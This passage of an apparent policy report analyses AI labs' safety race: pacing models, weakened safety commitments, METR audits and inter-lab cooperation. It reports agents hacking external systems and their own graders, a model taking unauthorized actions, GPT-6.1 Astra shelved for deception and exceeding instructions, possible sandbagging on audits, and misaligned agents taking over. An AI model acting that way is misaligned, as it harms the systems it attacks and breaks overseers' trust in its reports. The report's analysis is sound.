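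Firms can also wait too long to pause. Models that are already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so pausing carries risk as well as slowing growth. At a hazard rate of 0.06, two evenly matched firms would pause if they were up to 0.64 units above the threshold, a gap that would take about 15 months to close. If they were further above it, they would race.

### Why both can prefer pacing and still race

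At a hazard rate of 0.06, each firm gets 14.3 if both pace and 12.5 if both race. Racing is still an equilibrium because, if the firms are level and only one slows down, the other moves ahead and determines the risk. The slower firm then faces the same hazard with a worse product.

A firm that is already ahead can remove the risk by keeping to the threshold, but only until its rival passes it. This temporary reduction in risk is worth losing the lead only if the hazard rate is above (1 − g)α, or 0.08 in the example. Above that rate, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race.

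Between 0.05 and 0.08, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing is an equilibrium if each firm keeps to the threshold as long as the other does, and if both would race forever once either broke away. Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't explain how two firms that expect a race would come to expect restraint.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

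Firms might escape the race if they could stop publicly and permanently. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. In its model, the danger comes only from developing AI further, not from using existing AI. Once the risk is high enough, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, because nobody can overtake it. Each firm knows this, so it can stop and rely on the other to follow. If both can see each other's decisions immediately, they never race beyond a certain point.

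This solution depends on the firms trusting each other to act rationally. If each thinks the other may be a fanatic that will never stop, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race. At this level of trust, better monitoring can do harm, because a firm that will quickly see its rival stop has less reason to stop first. Very fast monitoring makes stopping possible again. Real labs would struggle to prove that they had stopped for good, since they would still have the chips and staff to restart.

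### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Because labs use new AI models privately before releasing them, Fudenberg and Koh also add a lag to the model with adjustable speeds. It takes L years for a firm's progress to bring in profits, create risk and become visible to its rival. A firm that secretly races for that long gains a lead of (1 − g)L units before its rival can respond, and then keeps that lead.

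With the figures above and a hazard rate of 0.06, breaking away from a shared pace is worth

20 − 7.5 × exp(−0.05L).

The value of cheating is 12.5 if rivals notice immediately, and it reaches 14.3, the value of pacing, if they take about 5.4 years to notice. Pacing is sustainable at any shorter lag. But if the hazard rate is only 0.051, pacing is barely better than racing, and cheating is worth more than pacing if rivals take more than about six months to notice, which is less time than OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-4.

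Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research. This would help most when the danger is barely high enough for firms to prefer pacing. Above a hazard rate of 0.08, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, although firms that start at the same level could still race.

### How a commercial prize makes labs hurry

Gan's November model covers the period in which AI overtakes human scientists. It estimates how far competing labs might depart from the pace they would choose together. In the model, three equal labs divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research, with the safety share fixed at 5%. A disaster at any lab destroys the value of all three.

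The lab that wins the market also gets a commercial prize, which Gan assumes is half of the industry's value. Arriving a month earlier than a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by about 1.08. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who are level with each other would win 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three arrived at the same time.

Delay reduces risk in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of delay cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. But a slower lab also spends more months with models that are already dangerous. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would increase the total risk, so even labs acting together would not slow down.

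Suppose that a month's delay by all three labs would reduce the cumulative hazard by V percentage points. If only one lab delays, the reduction is V/3, and all three labs benefit from it:

- The lab that delays counts only its own benefit of V/3. It loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because its profits arrive later, and 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It slows down only if V is above 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, the figure that Gan's formula gives for three labs.
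- For the three labs together, the benefits add up to V, and the only cost is the 0.25%, because one of them will win the prize anyway. They would want the delay if V is above 0.25.

Labs therefore hurry because they want the prize and because they ignore the danger they impose on one another. A rule that set every lab's research share at the same level, the one that maximizes their joint payoff, would remove both problems. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 75% chance of disaster if the three labs race.

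| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

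The common rule comes close to stopping capability research, partly because the labs in the model are very patient, with a discount rate of 3% a year, and because sales during the period don't affect their payoffs. A lab with tens of billions of dollars in compute bills due each year would be less willing to wait. If the labs would accept no more than a year's delay, a common rule would reduce the risk much less.

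One lab can achieve little alone. If it adopts the research share from the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each could gain by breaking it.

If every lab published its findings immediately, both reasons to hurry would disappear. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would make its rivals' models more dangerous too, so each would have as much reason for caution as the industry as a whole. A delay before publication would give the discoverer a head start and restore some of the incentive to race. Letting METR see a lab's progress, by contrast, helps rivals check one another without showing them how to build the same models.

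### How far the estimates depend on the assumptions

The scenario's main figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August that assumes three companies, an 18-month race and a 75% risk of AI takeover "for the sake of example". It also assumes that strict regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%, and Gan uses this guess to set how effective safety research is in the scenario. The results therefore show how the parts of the argument fit together, but they are not forecasts.

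Gan also considers a case with a 25% chance of disaster, which a common rule reduces to 3.8%. The gap is then 21 percentage points instead of 69, and making the prize independent of speed closes 69% of it, compared with 91% in the original case. These percentages also depend on the order of the changes. If the labs first take full account of the danger their research poses to one another, the prize explains only 20% of the 21-point gap and 39% of the 69-point gap. Neither cause has a single correct share because the two reinforce each other.

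For some assumptions, the calibration fails. Gan chooses the strength of the prize so that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, but no strength gives that result if

- the race takes less than about 13 months, or
- the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12%.

In a very short race, a lab that hurries spends less time with dangerous models, so slowing down reduces the risk less. If disaster is unlikely, labs would spend more than half their compute on research even if speed didn't help them win. Labs could still race in both cases. For example, when Gan keeps the prize at its original strength and shortens the race to 12 months, the labs spend 95% of their compute on research.

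Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of disaster was 5% to 10%, which is below the limit. The researchers weren't asked about a race at full speed, so the figure for one should be higher. But if it isn't, impatience and disregard for other labs' losses are enough to explain a race, and making the prize less important would not stop it.

### Safety audits without a speed limit

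In late September, Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to voluntary safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

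Gan finds that such an agreement could make the race safer but would not slow it, because each lab would gain as much as before from arriving early. If the audits led every lab to increase safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also feel safer going faster, so they would raise capability research from 50% of their compute to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on capability research, the risk would be about 4%.

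Audits might instead help labs get more from the safety research they already do. If that research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the original pace. But the labs would speed up in response, which would raise the risk to 66% and undo about a quarter of the improvement.

A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a large benefit, and Gan's model leaves out some of what auditors do. An auditor who finds that an AI system is trying to deceive its developers might persuade a lab to delay it, even though the accord doesn't require a delay. Gan models only how labs would respond to the extra safety, not how well the audits would work.

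### Whether a larger lead encourages restraint

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger lead can make a leader less careful, whereas most earlier race models suggest that a leader can be more careful when it is further ahead. A leader that slows down lets its rival catch up and so gives up the extra profit from its lead. When the lead is larger, the leader gives up more profit, and the two firms take longer to reach the point where both keep to the threshold.

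Take the example with a hazard rate of 0.06, and suppose that the leader is on the threshold and G units ahead. If it slows down, and the rival joins it at the safe pace after catching up, this is worth

10 + 4.3 × exp(−0.2G)

times its current annual profit. Racing forever is worth 12.5. With a lead of one year's work at full speed, slowing down is worth 13.5, so the leader does it. With a lead of four years, slowing down is worth only 11.9, and the leader races. The switch comes at about 2.7 years. If the hazard rate is above 0.08, the leader slows down however far ahead it is.

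Gan doesn't study unequal labs, but under the formula for winning the prize, a lab gains less from speed as its lead grows. Gaining a month on both rivals raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.5% when all three labs are level, by 2.1% when it is already a year ahead, and by only 0.6% when it is three years ahead, because by then it has almost certainly won.

The two models differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume that every extra unit of lead brings in more profit for as long as it lasts, while Gan assumes that a lead only improves the chance of winning a prize of fixed size. Today's market looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, since labs can charge more while their AI models are ahead. Gan's model would be more realistic if AI-run research gave one lab permanent control of the market.

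Both effects are small when the lead is only three months, which is closer to the gaps between today's leading labs. In the example, slowing down is worth 14.1 to the leader, compared with 14.3 for firms that are level. In Gan's formula, the gain from another month is still about 2.5%.

### What outsiders could measure

How labs divide their compute would be among the easiest of these quantities to check. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic spent 50% to 60% of their compute on research and training in 2025, close to the 50% that Gan assumes. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors enough access to labs to verify such figures. Telling safety research from capability research would be harder, because much work serves both purposes. The proposed solution is to make labs publish nearly everything they do with the compute they count as safety research, so that they would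 have little reason to use that compute to get ahead.

Auditors could also test unreleased models, which would show how far ahead a lab is and how long it keeps its progress hidden. A lab might train its models to do badly on these tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by training a model further on the tested tasks to bring out its real ability.

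The commercial quantities are harder to estimate. Researchers could study how a lab's revenue changes when it or a rival releases a better model, to get a rough idea of α and β. It would be much harder to estimate the size of Gan's prize or how much a month's head start helps to win it, since nobody has won it yet. Even if we knew that labs were racing as fast as Gan assumes, many combinations of prize size and head-start advantage would explain their speed equally well.

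Nobody can currently measure the safety threshold or the hazard rate. Tests can show that one model is more capable than another, but no common scale shows whether safety research has kept up. The AI Futures Project suggests averaging the judgments of several independent risk assessors, but acknowledges that the judgments would be subjective and that labs would pressure the assessors.

Disagreement about the hazard rate could be enough to prevent restraint. In the example with a cutoff of 0.05, a lab that estimates the rate at 0.06 would gain from a shared pace, while a lab that estimates it at 0.04 would prefer to race regardless of what its rival does. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change the outcome even if the labs' profits and the distance between the labs stayed the same.

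## How competition has affected labs' safety decisions

Labs seldom explain why they shortened a test or held back a model, so it is often hard to tell whether competition was the reason. The best evidence is a statement from the company or its staff that cites competition. Otherwise we have to infer the motive from the timing, which is much weaker evidence.

### Shorter tests and late safety reports

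In 2023, as Microsoft and Google hurried to release chatbots, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace told colleagues in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. According to The New York Times, which saw the email, Schillace believed that the first company to launch a new kind of product wins in the long run just because it started first. Research on first movers gives this belief little support, but holding it can still make a company less careful.

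OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. The Financial Times reported that by April 2025, OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models, and that some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. The evidence that competition caused the change comes from anonymous people familiar with the tests. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new procedures combined automated tests with in-depth reviews. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months.

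OpenAI seems to have chosen GPT-4o's launch date first and fitted safety testing around it. The Washington Post reported that safety staff had to squeeze their tests into about a week to meet a May 2024 launch date. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

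Labs have also published safety reports well after releasing the models. In early 2025, OpenAI published the report on its research agent, Deep Research, about three weeks after release, and Google took about as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4, which had briefly led Epoch AI's index. Google attributed its delay to Gemini 2.5 Pro having been an experimental release. Competition is only an inferred cause of these delays, because the reports could also have been late if the labs had simply given them low priority.

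### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some safety policies mention competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what protections it requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

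The reasoning makes some sense for a single lab, because OpenAI's protections prevent less harm if criminals can already use a competitor's unprotected model. But every lab can reason the same way. Once two labs have relaxed their safeguards, a third has an even better excuse to do so, and if it does, a regulator trying to stop the misuse has to deal with three models instead of one.

Critics objected to the clause at the time (Fortune, 2025), and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged that the framework as a whole wasn't much of a commitment. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It still relies on the Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on its legal obligations.

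When OpenAI added this clause, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had contained a similar one since October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on other companies adopting them too.

In its original safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this promise in the third version, in February 2026. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His explanation makes this the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment.

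TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise resembles the race models in which a leader can be more cautious when it is well ahead. But the top labs have been so close that Anthropic could nearly always argue that it had no clear lead.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included the change in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the list and a long reply from Amodei, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed decisions that he said had been very costly for Anthropic, such as refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.

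### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. The company would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race late in development that left no time for safety precautions.

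OpenAI appears never to have acted on this promise. It came closest in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. There is no public evidence that the directors were trying to carry out the charter.

The promise would be hard to enforce because OpenAI decides whether its conditions are met. Anthropic presents itself as safety-conscious and has led OpenAI on several measures since June 2026. OpenAI could still say that Anthropic isn't close to AGI, that it isn't careful enough, or that OpenAI is just as close. Giving up would also be far more expensive than in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to sell. It now has customers, enormous compute bills and investors who expect a return.

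### Models and training runs that labs held back

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of selling it. A year later, the company explained that it wanted to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities, and that it had begun to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. So Anthropic held back partly to avoid speeding up the field, but this did not prevent the rush that began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

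The more recent cases followed a series of accidents. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the software grading their work. Anthropic had incidents in July too, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks and was the second of the leading labs to disclose such a pause.

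On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at doing tasks without human help, and that the company had launched three other models in September.

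Competition didn't prevent OpenAI from holding the model back. It may have encouraged the decision, since customers won't want an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions, but OpenAI didn't give that reason. The commercial cost was probably modest, because customers waited at most about seven weeks for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI was selling by 17 November.

Anthropic's latest delay is different because no accident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It also moved more than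 100 technical staff from developing models to alignment and related work (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But investors showed no sign of objecting. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its initial public offering.

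The six-week delay may do little to slow progress. Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments in the meantime, so they may begin training in January with a better method than they would have used in November. Sales of the finished model could still start six weeks late.

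Outsiders also can't tell what Anthropic would have done without the pause. In the replies to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for the later stages of training anyway.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a restriction that could matter more, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how much each rule would delay two milestones if a lab followed it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

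| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Each model reaches the researchers later, so the next one takes longer to build, and the delays add up. Lifland thinks even the longer wait is not enough and would prefer to pause capabilities research while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

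### Amodei's race to the top

In two essays on pacing, Amodei explains why his company is still in a race that it fears. In September, he argued that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" and that labs should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet.

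He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, common limits agreed on by democratic countries and their labs, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

The November essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out a plan for legislation and defends Anthropic's general strategy, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". The idea is that a successful lab can make its competitors more careful in several ways:

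- **Hiring:** Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice.
- **Customers and the media:** buyers and journalists sometimes put similar pressure on competitors.
- **Published methods:** other labs can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic has made public.

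Amodei admits the strategy has a serious drawback. It works best for a lab in first place, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Each improved version of Claude gives OpenAI and Google another reason to hurry, and it gives their researchers a stronger model to use.

The strategy therefore depends partly on how much influence a lab loses by coming second. In a footnote, Amodei says a lab in second place can still have some effect. Calvin's list includes a blunter statement from Anthropic after the White House accord in September: "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. If a close second has nearly as much influence as the leader, Anthropic could slow down a little without losing much of its ability to improve the industry.

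RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives a further reason for a lab to stay ahead in AI development. Suppose a lab believes there is an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. It would then expect stopping alone to lower the chance from 80% to 60%. But two labs can each believe this about the other, and then both will keep racing even though at least one of them must be wrong.

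### Whether good practices really spread

The history of written safety policies seems at first to support Amodei. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* called both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies "real and costly commitments", though incomplete ones.

But Anthropic may not deserve most of the credit. The evaluation group now called METR had already promoted the idea, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. OpenAI had the best model at the time, so if it did copy Anthropic, the leader followed a lab that was behind it. That weakens the argument that a lab has to lead the field to influence others. Competitor clauses also spread through the industry, so labs may copy the exceptions in one another's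 policies as readily as the commitments.

Outside review of risk assessments is a more recent example. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the assessment in October 2025 with an independent review by METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment, begun the following February, of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

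The order of events fits a race to the top, but METR organized the trial, so its own efforts could explain why three more companies took part. OpenAI had also let the same group test GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, well before Anthropic's report. There is no public evidence in either case that a company changed its behaviour because it was losing recruits or customers to Anthropic. That part of the theory rests mainly on Amodei's own account.

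Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the hiring evidence could also mislead the companies. People who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so its competitors may overestimate how much recruits care about safety. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even Anthropic's standards are far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvements in safety do not make up for the race to superintelligence.

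### Why critics want someone else to set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere, but argues that a company winning the race should not decide how fast it goes. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He expects the company to revise them if they get in its way.

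A leader can gain from a slowdown that applies to everyone, because it keeps its place for longer. Followers also have selfish reasons to support one, since it stops the leader from pulling further ahead. Karpf reports that both Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. A proposal can be good policy even if it helps its author. Karpf's argument about who should enforce the rules is more persuasive.

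Amodei has since moved closer to Karpf on that question. In November he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, training and internal use. Critics doubt how far Anthropic would support such a power in practice. Calvin complained that a draft bill the company had shared with Congress would make it extremely hard for the government to use one.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for withholding the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be making the decision. A lab that shelves one model voluntarily can still release the next when it is short of money or has fallen behind its competitors.

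### How far outsiders can check a lab's claims

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best test so far of what an outside evaluator can find out. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review, expecting Anthropic to change the public report. This suggests that an outsider with no legal authority can persuade a lab to correct its argument.

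In October, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's next report, on whether its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably prevent many of the worst outcomes.

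METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less trust in the models' alignment or in Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as Anthropic builds more capable models to stay ahead of its competitors.

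The terms of the review also limited what METR could learn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, although it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

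Anthropic has since given METR much better access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Greater access has already allowed METR to give a more specific warning. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could remove private information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on them.

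Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the labs to be a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Karpf adds that evaluators with desks in Anthropic's offices will eventually apply for jobs there because it pays so well. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

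Amodei compares METR's role to that of banking supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But a bank can't send its supervisors away, and they can call on the government to punish it. METR can warn the public about a dangerous model, but it can't make Anthropic stop using it, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

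## Shared standards and joint safety work

Labs can also help and check one another. A lab that discovers a way to trick its own model into explaining how to make a nerve agent can warn its competitors, whose models may have the same weakness. It can do this without revealing how it trained the model.

### What rivals can share

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several ways for labs to work together, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, exchanging safety methods and writing common standards. Some kinds of sharing cost a lab much more than others:

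- Threat information, such as how a criminal group disguises its accounts, helps a rival block the same group but is almost useless for building a better model.
- Test methods let labs compare results, though a rival can also train its models to pass a test it has seen.
- Incident reports help others avoid the same mistake, but they can embarrass the lab that made it.
- Safety techniques can be valuable commercially. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.
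- Technical interfaces let one company's products work with another's, which makes it easier for customers to leave.

A lab therefore has the least to lose from sharing threat information.

### When cooperation lasts

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats safety as a collective action problem, in which all companies would benefit if they all took care, but each is tempted to cut corners. The paper uses "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, which companies can do while still competing on everything else.

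Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that its rival will be careful. It should be careful too if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Here a is what the company gets if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only its rival is careful, and d if neither is. With invented values of a = 10, b = 2, c = 12 and d = 5, no amount of trust makes being careful the better choice, because the company gets more by cutting corners whatever the rival does. The table shows how that changes if audits expose a company that cuts corners and it loses some customers as a result, and the effect of a further change.

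| Situation | Values (a, b, c, d) | Trust needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 10, 2, 12, 5 | Cooperation never pays |
| Audits expose a company that cuts corners | 10, 2, 8, 5 | Above 60% |
| Audits, and customers pay more when the whole industry is safer | 12, 2, 8, 5 | Above 43% |
| Audits, and a careful company loses less to a careless rival | 10, 4, 8, 5 | Above 33% |
| Audits, and an accident would hurt both careless companies more | 10, 2, 8, 3 | Above 33% |

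Trust and the incentive to be careful reinforce each other. If a company can show that it has been careful, its rival's estimate of p rises, and the rival has more reason to be careful too. Suspicion can likewise give each company less reason to be careful.

Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, as they are now, because each gains more by breaking an agreement. Repeated dealings help, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But if AI advances so fast that one breach could decide the race, the other companies will have no time to retaliate.

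The formula also assumes that everyone can tell careful labs from careless ones. In practice, labs can disagree in good faith about whether a shorter test is a breach or an improvement, and a lab can neglect safety without intending to.

### Working together in practice

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they exchange | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as of 2025 | Warnings about threats and weaknesses, advice on good practice | Members signed an agreement, but sharing is voluntary |
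| Cross-testing, summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to models, test results | No continuing commitment |
| AILuminate benchmark, since 2024 | MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers | Common test questions and grades | Nothing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Standards and good practice, at regular meetings | Nothing in law |

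No Chinese lab belongs to the forum or signed the accord, although Chinese models are the leaders' closest open-weight competitors.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that the big developers set up to work on the safety of their most capable models. In March 2025 its members agreed to warn one another about flaws in safeguards, threats from outsiders, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Felstead notes that very little is public about how this works. Some secrecy makes sense because publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the members share anything important. The forum also runs a fund for independent safety research. The fund started with a little over $10 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on research and training compute in a single day in 2025.

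Felstead argues that labs can go further by dealing with each other directly, since two labs can exchange technical help and make binding commitments that would be harder to arrange through a forum. In the best-known attempt, in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. A rival's tests are useful because a lab tends to look for the failures it already knows about.

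Each lab found problems in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own models answered more of them but also made more false statements.

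Weeks before the two companies published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. It said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests. Rivals can evidently cooperate on testing during a commercial dispute, but the access depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

A common benchmark requires less trust, because a third party runs the test. AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark, tests each model with more than 12,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. It grades each model from "poor" to "excellent", partly by comparing the model's share of unsafe answers with that of reference models. But the first version tested only single answers from chatbots, so it could not have detected an agent breaking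 into other companies' computers during a long task, as happened in 2026.

### The White House accord

The six companies signed the accord on 29 September, after those break-ins. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

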